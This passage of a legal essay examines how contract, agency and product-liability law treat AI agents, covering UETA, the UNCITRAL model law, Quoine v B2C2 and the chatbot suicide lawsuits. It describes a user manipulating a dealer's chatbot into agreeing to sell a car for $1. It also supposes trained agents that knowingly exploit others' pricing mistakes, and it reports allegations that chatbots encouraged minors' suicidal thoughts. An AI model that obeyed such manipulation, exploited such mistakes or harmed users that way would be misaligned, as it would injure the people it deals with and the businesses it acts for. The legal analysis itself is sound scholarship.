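President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, two months before the Ninth Circuit ruled. Most of the order concerns the government's cyber defences and a voluntary scheme for assessing powerful models before release. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing several criminal laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. This includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for later criminal or unlawful use.

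The order therefore treats AI agents as things people employ. "Employ" can also mean "hire", but beside "utilizes AI" it more naturally means "use", and the section is aimed at the person who uses the agent. The order's closing provisions use "agents" in its legal sense, in a standard clause about claims against the United States and its "officers, employees, or agents", a phrase nobody would take to include software.

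The order does not define an AI agent, and a president cannot amend a criminal statute by executive order. The order also would not have resolved Amazon's case, because Section 4 applies only to access that is already illegal, and both Perplexity and its customers arguably use the Assistant.

### What delegation can transfer

If an AI system is a tool, its user gives it no authority. A customer who shops through the Assistant is then using her own permission to enter Amazon's store, subject to any conditions Amazon has attached. She can delegate a task only to a person or a company, as the employers allegedly did with Workday.

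Under agency law, a customer could authorize an AI agent to buy a charger in her name and bill it to her account. She could not give the agent Amazon's consent, just as a shopper could not give her assistant a store's consent. Apparent authority would not help, because it depends on the customer's conduct, not on Amazon's consent. Because an AI agent may have more than one principal, a court would also have to decide whether it was acting for the customer, for Perplexity or for both.

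An AI system with legal personality could hold its own permissions. Amazon could admit one system and bar another by name, and a barred system that entered anyway would itself commit a wrong. Amazon's customer still could not override the ban. Such a system might also have its own duty not to discriminate against job applicants, but employers would keep theirs.

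## Contracts made by automated systems

A customer who uses an AI agent to buy a charger may not see the price before the order goes through, and the shop may have no employee monitoring the sale. In contract law, a contract is an agreement between persons, so it is not obvious who has agreed to terms that no human has read.

Judges first found the agreement in contracts made through simple machines by looking at what the owner had done beforehand. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the English High Court applied the same idea to software that sold insurance. A broker typed in a customer's details, and the program calculated a price and issued a policy under criteria the insurers had approved. The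 court held that a policy bound the insurer even if the insurer did not yet know about it.

In both cases humans had set the price or the rules for calculating it. An AI agent that negotiates a price may have no such rules to follow. Legislatures have mostly dealt with this by attributing the software's actions to whoever uses it.

### Electronic agents in American statutes

The main American statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws for the states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

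Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. This covers an online shop's checkout and a factory's program for reordering parts. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, is almost identical. The drafters say the intention needed for agreement "flows from the programing and use of the machine". For example, a shop owner who switches on an automated checkout has agreed in advance to the sales it will make.

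An electronic agent is a tool of the person who uses it, according to the official comment, and is not a legal agent despite its name. Under section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the comment says includes the acts of the person's human and electronic agents. In the comment's example, a purchase order is attributable to the buyer whether she types it herself, her employee types it with her authority, or her computer issues it because stock has fallen to a level she programmed in.

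The third example is easy because the computer stays within the limits its owner set. If an employee orders too much, the seller can often rely on apparent authority. The comment has no example of a computer that orders too much, and the drafters left most questions of attribution to other law. But they wrote in their introduction that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine". On that view, which is also the instrumentality principle, an excessive order is still the buyer's own, and she has to rely on the law of mistake to avoid the contract.

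The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws also foresaw that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and rewriting their own instructions. Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of this. That would let a court uphold contracts made by a program that learns, but it would not make the program a party, since the Act's definition of "person" covers only humans and organisations. Such autonomy does weaken one of the drafters' reasons for holding users responsible, that a tool "has no independent volition of its own". Their other reason, that the user chose to put the machine to work, applies regardless of the machine's abilities.

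Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Its definition of an electronic agent is nearly the same, but specifies that nobody reviews the action "at the time", so a shopkeeper who checks her software's purchases every Friday is still using an electronic agent. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

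E-SIGN requires attribution but does not specify when it exists, and UETA's only test is whether the act was the person's own. This is enough for ordinary online shopping, where nobody doubts whose website it is. When an AI agent has ignored its instructions, a court applying either statute has to rely on older law. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* accepts that UETA applies to AI agents that make purchases, but treats responsibility for their mistakes as an open question.

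### Attribution in the UN model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that tries to harmonise trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like UETA, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. It covers any computer system that can act without needing human review or intervention, whether or not the system's output is predictable.

Article 7 is more explicit about attribution than either American statute. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an act, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution. So if a purchasing system orders 10,000 bolts instead of 1,000, the order is still the buyer's, although other rules may release the buyer from it.

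The guide published with the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided calling the systems "autonomous", or their outputs "decisions", in case either word implied a will. They did not intend the Model Law to replace agency law. If a purchasing manager runs a system that places an order for her employer, article 7 might attribute the order to her, and agency law would then attribute it to the employer.

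Earlier UN texts assumed that the parties to a contract programmed or operated the software themselves. The newer text recognises that a third company often runs the software and that the parties have little control over how it works. The guide suggests identifying the user by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the act, what kind of contract it was and what is customary in the trade.

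These factors can conflict. In the earlier example of a retailer's shopping assistant that buys a customer the wrong laptop, the retailer deployed the assistant and controls its settings, but the customer receives the laptop. In a draft set of contract terms for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) suggest that when both sides use the same system, each should answer for the kinds of action that side would normally take. Customers place orders and retailers accept them, so under this rule the customer bought the laptop. Whether she can return it is a separate question.

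### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Attribution establishes who made a contract, but not whether a contract made by mistake should stand. That often depends on what the other party knew, but software has no knowledge in the legal sense. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others always have someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own offers. The program could no longer retrieve prices from other exchanges and stopped making new offers for trades between ether and bitcoin. By 19 April few offers were left.

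B2C2, another market-maker, used software that calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. The software's designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it would not stop when there were no offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Two other users, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually used the available offers to estimate whether borrowers could repay. Because so few offers were left, it wrongly flagged these two as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

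The court held that the trades were valid contracts, although nobody had known beforehand that they would happen or at what price. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible, so Quoine had no right to cancel the trades unless the contracts were defective for some other reason. Quoine argued that the two buyers had made a mistake.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake, but only if that party behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that if the traders had met face to face on the floor of an exchange, B2C2 would almost certainly have noticed that the price was absurd. The majority called this comparison "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to deal through software and had not reserved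 any right to review the results.

The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority also considered what he or anyone else running the program learned later, up to the moment of each trade. Otherwise a company could discover that its software was exploiting an error and leave it running.

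B2C2 won on this test. Boonen had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He chose that price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. He had not considered the exchange's forced purchases for borrowers, and he did not know about Quoine's fault. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently, which would be surprising if he had set the price to exploit such a fault.

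The Singapore Court of Appeal had a second reason for rejecting the claim of mistake. It held that the buyers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but were not mistaken about the price, which both sides' programs had agreed on exactly as designed. This was enough to show that the contracts were not void, so the court did not strictly need the programmer test on that point. The test mattered more for Quoine's argument that the contracts could be set aside for unconscionable conduct, because the court left open whether such relief requires a mistake about a term. Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented.

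### When nobody chose the behaviour

The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges could therefore trace the trades back to the person who had decided what the program should do.

If B2C2 had instead trained a system in simulated markets and rewarded it for profit, the system might have learned that extreme offers sometimes succeed when an exchange is nearly empty because other traders' software has failed. It would then have been doing what Quoine accused Boonen of doing, perhaps without anyone at B2C2 having thought of it. B2C2 would keep the money under a rule based only on what the programmers actually knew. Programmers know less about how a system will behave when more of its behaviour is left to training.

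Low and Mik, two commentators the court quoted, had raised a similar worry about ordinary trading software. They argued that users of a program would be unaware of each contract, so they could never know of the other side's mistake and would be immune from the doctrine. The court replied that a programmer need only have a type of mistake in mind, not the particular one that occurs. This reply also helps with learned behaviour, at least where it is enough that the programmer ought to have known. A developer who rewards a system for profit and never checks how it earns that profit has some reason to expect it to exploit other people's errors. But the victim would still have to show unconscionable conduct, which is hard to find in someone who merely failed to check.

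Whether the programmer's knowledge is a good guide depends on whether a human chose the program's behaviour, not on whether the program is deterministic. A program that picks a random price between 9 and 11 bitcoin is not deterministic, but its programmer knows exactly what it does. An engineer can set up a language model to give the same answer each time to the same question, even though nobody decided what that answer should be.

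It may also be unclear who the programmer is. The company that trained a general-purpose model probably knows nothing about a particular sale, but the business that wrote the model's instructions or the user who typed the request may know a good deal. If a reseller tells an AI agent to search for goods that shops have mispriced by accident and to buy them before anyone notices, the reseller's state of mind is easier to prove than Boonen's was. The court's reference to the person running the program allows courts to consider what the business or user knew.

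A harder case arises when an AI agent writes in its working notes that a price must be a mistake and then places the order, while its user sees only the receipt. If a human assistant had done this, agency law would generally treat her knowledge as her employer's. If the software is a tool, nobody knew of the mistake unless the user read the notes or should have read them. A contract rule could treat both cases alike without making software a legal agent, but UNCITRAL did not adopt one. Its working group considered a provision on state of mind, which might have directed courts to consider how a system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The group decided that legal systems differed too much and left the matter to judges.

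### Unexpected actions and typing errors

Under the Model Law, a business generally bears the risk of what its own system does, but article 8 contains an optional exception for unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected. The parties can agree on a different rule.

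Suppose a wholesaler's system offers coffee machines for €4 instead of €400. A café owner who sees the offer could hardly believe the price was intended, so she cannot hold the wholesaler to it. If the system offers them for €360, she has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the wholesaler has to deliver.

Article 8 would change the legal test in *Quoine* but not necessarily the result. The test would be what each side could reasonably have expected or known, and bad faith would not be required. Pulsar and Tomita would have a good case on the first condition, because few borrowers expect to pay 250 times the market price. On the second, any trader who saw the offers would have realised that something was wrong, but nobody at B2C2 saw them in time. Under the guide, what matters is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. If that person is also relying on unattended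 software, B2C2 still wins, and it benefits from not monitoring its trades. It would be more sensible to expect a professional trader to have an alarm for prices so far from the market. Even then, B2C2 could argue that Quoine's term making trades irreversible was an agreement to a different rule.

UETA's rule on errors, in section 10, is narrower and mainly protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. If a customer types 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives her no chance to check or correct the order, she can cancel it, provided she reports the error promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not benefited from them. Sellers can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage, but they cannot remove the right to cancel through their terms and conditions.

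This protection probably doesn't apply if the customer sends an AI agent and the agent mistakenly orders 100. The rule applies to an error "made by the individual", and the official comment classes an electronic agent's own error as a system error. The customer could argue that the agent's acts count as hers under section 9, so its errors should too. That argument has some logic but fits badly with the comment. A second rule in section 10 could help her if she and the shop had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and the shop failed to follow it, but few consumers make such agreements.

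In most cases, therefore, the ordinary law of mistake applies to a mistake by an AI agent. American contract law generally lets a mistaken party cancel the contract if the mistake was serious, the other side had reason to know of it, and the mistaken party did not bear the risk. This is close to article 8, except that a court may ask whether someone who lets software do her shopping has accepted the risk that it will sometimes make mistakes.

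### A Chevrolet for a dollar

In December 2023 Chris Bakke used a chatbot built on ChatGPT on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then said that he wanted a 2024 Tahoe, which sells for more than $50,000, and that his budget was $1. The chatbot agreed to the deal and called it legally binding, but Bakke did not get the car.

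The statutes do not make the dealer's position very difficult, although people often tell this story as if the chatbot had nearly sold the car. Under UETA, a contract could have been formed without a human acting for the dealership, and section 9 attributes the chatbot's messages to the dealer. But a message attributed to the dealer is not necessarily an offer. Section 14 leaves that question to ordinary contract law, under which the test is how a reasonable person in Bakke's position would have understood the exchange. Bakke had just dictated the chatbot's answer, so he could not reasonably have thought that the dealer was offering him a car for a dollar.

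If there had been a contract, the dealer could probably have cancelled it for mistake, because Bakke had every reason to know of the error and had caused it. The special protection for typing errors would not have helped the dealer, because it covers only a human who makes an error while using someone else's automated system.

The programmer test from *Quoine* hardly matters here, because the person who stood to gain was a human whose knowledge was plain. But the court also held that there was no mistake about the price in *Quoine* because the programs had worked as designed, and Bakke could say the same of a chatbot that follows its users' instructions. The dealer's only mistake would then be about how its chatbot would behave, which would not make the contract void under the strict Singapore rule. If an employee had accidentally typed $1 into the dealer's price list, the mistake would plainly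 have concerned the price, as it did in *Digilandmall.com*, an earlier Singapore case on which the court relied. The customer's conduct is much the same in both situations, so it is odd for the result to depend on whether an employee or a chatbot produced the absurd price. Singapore courts could avoid this oddity by finding, as an American court probably would, that nobody had made a serious offer.

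Article 8 gives the clearest answer. Bakke knew that the dealer did not expect to sell a Tahoe for $1, and the dealer could not reasonably have expected the sale. The second point might be less obvious today, because every business knows that users try to manipulate chatbots. But if courts asked only whether such manipulation was foreseeable, article 8 would stop protecting companies from the best-known tricks. Courts should ask whether the dealer could reasonably have expected this sale at this price, and even today it could not have.

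The rules are more useful when the bargain is more plausible. If the chatbot had offered an ordinary customer 8 percent off a Tahoe, she would have had no reason to doubt it. The dealer could not rely on article 8 and would have little chance of cancelling the contract for mistake. It could still argue that a chatbot on a dealer's website answers questions and does not conclude sales. That argument is reasonable for a car but much weaker for a shop whose chatbot takes orders and payments.

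### Buying agents that go over budget

Mistakes by a buyer's AI agent are harder to undo, because the seller usually cannot see them. Even a modest error rate adds up over many purchases. If an agent had an independent 10 percent chance of going over budget on each purchase, a user who made 20 purchases would have an 88 percent chance of overspending at least once.

Suppose a user sets a limit of $500 for a bicycle and her agent agrees to pay $540, a normal price. The purchase is hers under UETA and article 7. The seller did not know her limit and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so neither article 8 nor the usual American rule on mistake is likely to release her. If such agents were known to overspend one time in ten, the error would be hard to call unexpected, so she might not satisfy the first condition of article 8 either. This result is fair to the seller, who did nothing wrong, and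 the user's complaint is really against the company that supplied the agent.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European legislation, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The rules cover both the use of an assistant to make contracts and the contract under which a company supplies the assistant to the consumer. The UN Model Law does not cover the supply contract, although it does not prevent a user from suing her supplier. The wider scope is the main advantage of the European rules for the bicycle buyer, because her claim for the extra $40 depends on what the supplier promised or owed her. Like the Model Law, the European rules are only a proposal for legislatures.

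Businesses can agree in advance on how to deal with each other's software, without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner drafted terms for this purpose, which the Institute is developing with UNCITRAL but had not yet approved in May 2026. Under the terms, whoever uses a system generally bears the legal effects of what it does, but the terms offer several exceptions for unexpected outcomes. An outcome might count as unexpected because it falls outside limits written into the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from settings the user chose in accordance with the contract.

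The choice between these definitions matters because most versions of the exception, though not article 8, can apply even if the other side did not know that anything was wrong. If a manufacturer's system pays €3 for a part when its settings allowed only €2, the third definition could release the manufacturer even though the supplier never saw the settings. The draft reduces this risk by requiring each party's settings to match the limits in the contract. A supplier would still be safer with the first definition, because it can read the contract but not the manufacturer's software.

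One version also lets the user accept an unexpected but favorable outcome. A manufacturer whose system bought too much copper could keep the contract if the price of copper had risen that morning and reject it if the price had fallen. The manufacturer has to give prompt notice either way, but copper prices can move a lot in an hour. Under another version, the two companies review the action together, and the user is released only if both agree. That prevents speculation, but a supplier who has made a good sale has little reason to release the buyer.

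## Product liability for AI systems

A user whose AI agent overspends may have a contract claim against the company that supplied it. A pedestrian knocked down by a well-tested delivery robot usually has no contract with anyone involved and no negligence claim against the delivery company, but she may be able to sue the robot's maker under product liability law. Makers and sellers have to pay for injuries that a defective product causes, and under strict product liability she does not have to prove that any of them was careless.

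Treating an AI system as a product is a version of the instrument view, because a product owes no duties and acts for nobody. But it moves responsibility from the user to the maker. If a flaw in the steel makes a hammer's head fly off and injure a bystander, the manufacturer is liable, even though the carpenter swung the hammer.

A business that provides a service is normally liable only for negligence, so companies prefer to call their AI systems services. Product liability generally covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it would not have got Moffatt a refund from Air Canada.

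### Three kinds of defect

American courts distinguish manufacturing, design and warning defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. One example is a robot that leaves the factory with a cracked axle. A product has a design defect if its design makes the whole product line too dangerous, and a warning defect if its maker failed to give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

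Manufacturing defects are rare in software, since every copy of a model is normally identical. If a model complies with a request that its developer intended it to refuse, courts would probably treat the failure as a matter of design, because every copy has the same weakness, which results from the training methods the developer chose. A claimant might still argue that the failure is a manufacturing defect because the model did not behave as the developer intended. If courts accepted this argument, a claimant suing OpenAI, for example, could compare the company's published rules for its models with the conversation, and the company's care in training would be no defence.

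A warning must describe the particular danger and reach someone who can act on it. A notice that AI can make mistakes does not warn a parent that a child might become dependent on a chatbot. A warning also does not always excuse a maker that could reasonably have removed the danger.

### Expectations and safer designs

Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the risks of the design with the drawbacks of a safer one, such as higher cost or lost usefulness. Florida's Supreme Court chose the consumer-expectations test in 2015 and declined to make claimants prove that a safer design was available. California has let claimants use either test since 1978. The maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its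 risks under California's risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury.

The consumer-expectations test suits learned systems in one respect, because a jury can apply it to what a system did without knowing why. For example, parents do not expect a homework helper to encourage a child's suicidal thoughts. The test is less useful for unfamiliar products. California's Supreme Court limited it in 1994 to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform, and few people have a settled idea of how an AI agent should handle conflicting instructions on a web page. Expectations can also fall, so if chatbots became notorious for bad medical advice, their makers could argue that consumers did not expect better advice.

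Because a model's outputs vary, a court also has to decide how often a model must fail before it counts as defective. Brakes that fail once in a thousand stops are defective, and under the consumer-expectations test a jury could find the same of a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer after many good ones. The risk-utility test depends more on rates. Suppose people in distress have 10 million conversations a year with a chatbot, and it gives a dangerous answer in 100 of them. A filter would reduce that to 10 but would also cut off 50,000 harmless conversations. A court would have to decide whether preventing 90 dangerous answers justifies that loss, given that some of the people cut off might have needed the conversation.

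The claimant must also show that the safer design would probably have prevented her injury. If that design is a filter, this is a natural inference when the filter stops nine dangerous answers in ten, but not when it stops three in ten. An expert could get better evidence by replaying the conversation hundreds of times with and without the filter and counting the dangerous answers. This is possible only if the developer has kept the version of the model that the claimant used.

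The risk-utility test is close to negligence, since under both a court considers whether a reasonable maker would have adopted a safer design. Whether an AI system is a product or a service therefore matters most where a claimant can rely on consumer expectations, or where the maker has to justify its design.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI is an app whose users talk to chatbots called Characters, many of them modelled on fictional people. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mainly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. He died by suicide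 in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a Character.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let all but one of her claims proceed, including those for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact. As in *Mobley*, the judge assumed at this early stage that the plaintiff's allegations were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death.

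The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida's rule on strict liability comes from an earlier Restatement, which does not define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products. One court rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a boy to stab another child, and another rejected a similar claim about *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case brought by a man hit by a Lyft driver's car. He claimed the app had distracted the driver, and the court treated it as a product because his complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

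Conway drew the same line, holding that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had Characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. She also complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

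The distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check, which a jury can assess without reading any of the conversations. The stuttering is harder to classify, since an "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of what a Character says. A model's tendency to make romantic or dangerous remarks also comes from its training, which is part of its design. If every such tendency counts as design, almost nothing counts as expression, but if none does, product liability covers the age check and not the model. Conway did not have to resolve this, because Garcia had alleged enough defects of the simpler kind. Conway's point about causation is less convincing, because a violent novel is not a defective product, even though it may reach a child only because a bookshop failed to check his age.

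Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and supplied computing services the app needed to run. Conway noted that it would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. A company that helps a customer adapt its model is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only publishes its research.

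In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The defendants replied that she had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored his use of technology. Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to allege this, although a claimant who ignores a warning on the product usually loses.

The ruling never reached an appeals court. In July 2025 the court refused to allow an immediate appeal (National Law Review), and the case later settled (Futurism, *Bells Tolling*). *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports that since January 2026, Character.AI and Google have settled several suits over harm to users. Because of the settlements, we don't know whether a jury would have blamed the app's design. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had suggested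 that intermediate victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope".

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the Characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against young male customers. In a footnote, she cited a 1983 decision about a talking cat and added that a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own because it is not a person.

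Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. The defendants had compared the Characters to video-game characters and to people on social media, but in her view they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to a language model. Conway left the speech question open for later in the case, although Futurism wrote that she "swatted that down".

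Her doubts are compatible with *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling, which treated a chatbot's words as the company's own statements. The company can argue that if the words are its own when they mislead a customer, they are also its own when it claims freedom of speech. But a company may have to answer for words it did not choose, as it does for a clerk's mistake, without having expressed any view through them. Users, however, also have an interest in what they read. Someone who asks a chatbot about a political controversy would lose something if fear of lawsuits made it refuse to answer, whether or not a human chose the words.

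For that reason, a court may eventually have to give chatbot output some protection. That protection should not defeat every design claim, because requiring an age check restricts much less expression than making a company pay for its chatbot's discussion of a particular subject.

A claimant harmed by a false statement can also sue for defamation. Ryan and colleagues describe *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The court held that a reader could not reasonably have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, given the disclaimers and the context. It also considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors. Those efforts would not be a defence to a strict liability claim based on consumer expectations. Ryan and colleagues consider the ruling narrow because the person who received the false output knew it was false.

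### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases still pending

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had used ChatGPT. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the strict liability claim relies on consumer expectations, and that courts have typically seen software as a service. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines can still try to prove negligence.

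OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's answer that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents could use the second point to argue that, if the software detected signs of danger that often, a safer design would have ended the conversations or alerted someone.

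In the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), California judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination of *Raine* with similar suits on 3 February 2026. The title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI's filings in those cases describe it as a software-based service.

A related federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who first killed his mother, Suzanne Adams. A similar suit in state court concerns her death. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit while the state court considered its case, as the Daily Journal reports in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Product liability is particularly useful for claims like the one over Adams's death, because many states, including Florida, also let foreseeable bystanders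 sue.

In May 2026, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss another father's suit over his son's suicide. It argued that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are not suitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has since relied on foreseeability in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

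In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. The verdict encouraged plaintiffs, but it concerned social media and rested on negligence, which does not require a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California courts should go further and treat platform features as products. Futurism notes that chatbot cases concern output the company's own system generates, not other users' posts. This difference probably hurts chatbot companies, because a federal statute shields platforms from many claims over what their users post.

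Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes *Garcia* as part of a trend in which courts look at how a design functions instead of asking whether software in general is a product. In a survey of the litigation dated 28 August 2026, however, Ryan and colleagues found that the rulings for claimants had come at the pleading stage, before courts considered any evidence. They expected decisive rulings late in the year.

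*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed four more cases in San Francisco. The states mainly allege that the company made false claims about safety. They can win on that ground even if ChatGPT is a service.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985 and updated its rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The new directive (2024/2853) expressly makes software a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs in the cloud. It covers AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

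The directive settles the European argument over whether software is a product or a service, but a version of Conway's distinction remains, because the preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the answer was information. An injured user could reply that the software had generated the mistake, so the fault lay in how the product worked. The user's argument seems stronger, because a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to generate answers.

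A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the word "entitled" makes it harder for a company to defend itself by arguing that the public expects little of its products. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, as when a household robot learns from its owners' impatience to move faster and then runs into a toddler. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that it still controls. The preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

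Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time, although member states may limit it. An AI developer should rarely succeed with this defence by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular failure, because developers know that models sometimes behave unexpectedly and can test for many kinds of failure.

The rules on proof may help claimants most. Someone who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant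 may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The preamble's example of such difficulty is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. It does not cover a business's financial loss when its AI agent overpays a supplier.

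Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules continue to cover earlier software unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law consistently with it as far as they can.

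### The AI LEAD Act

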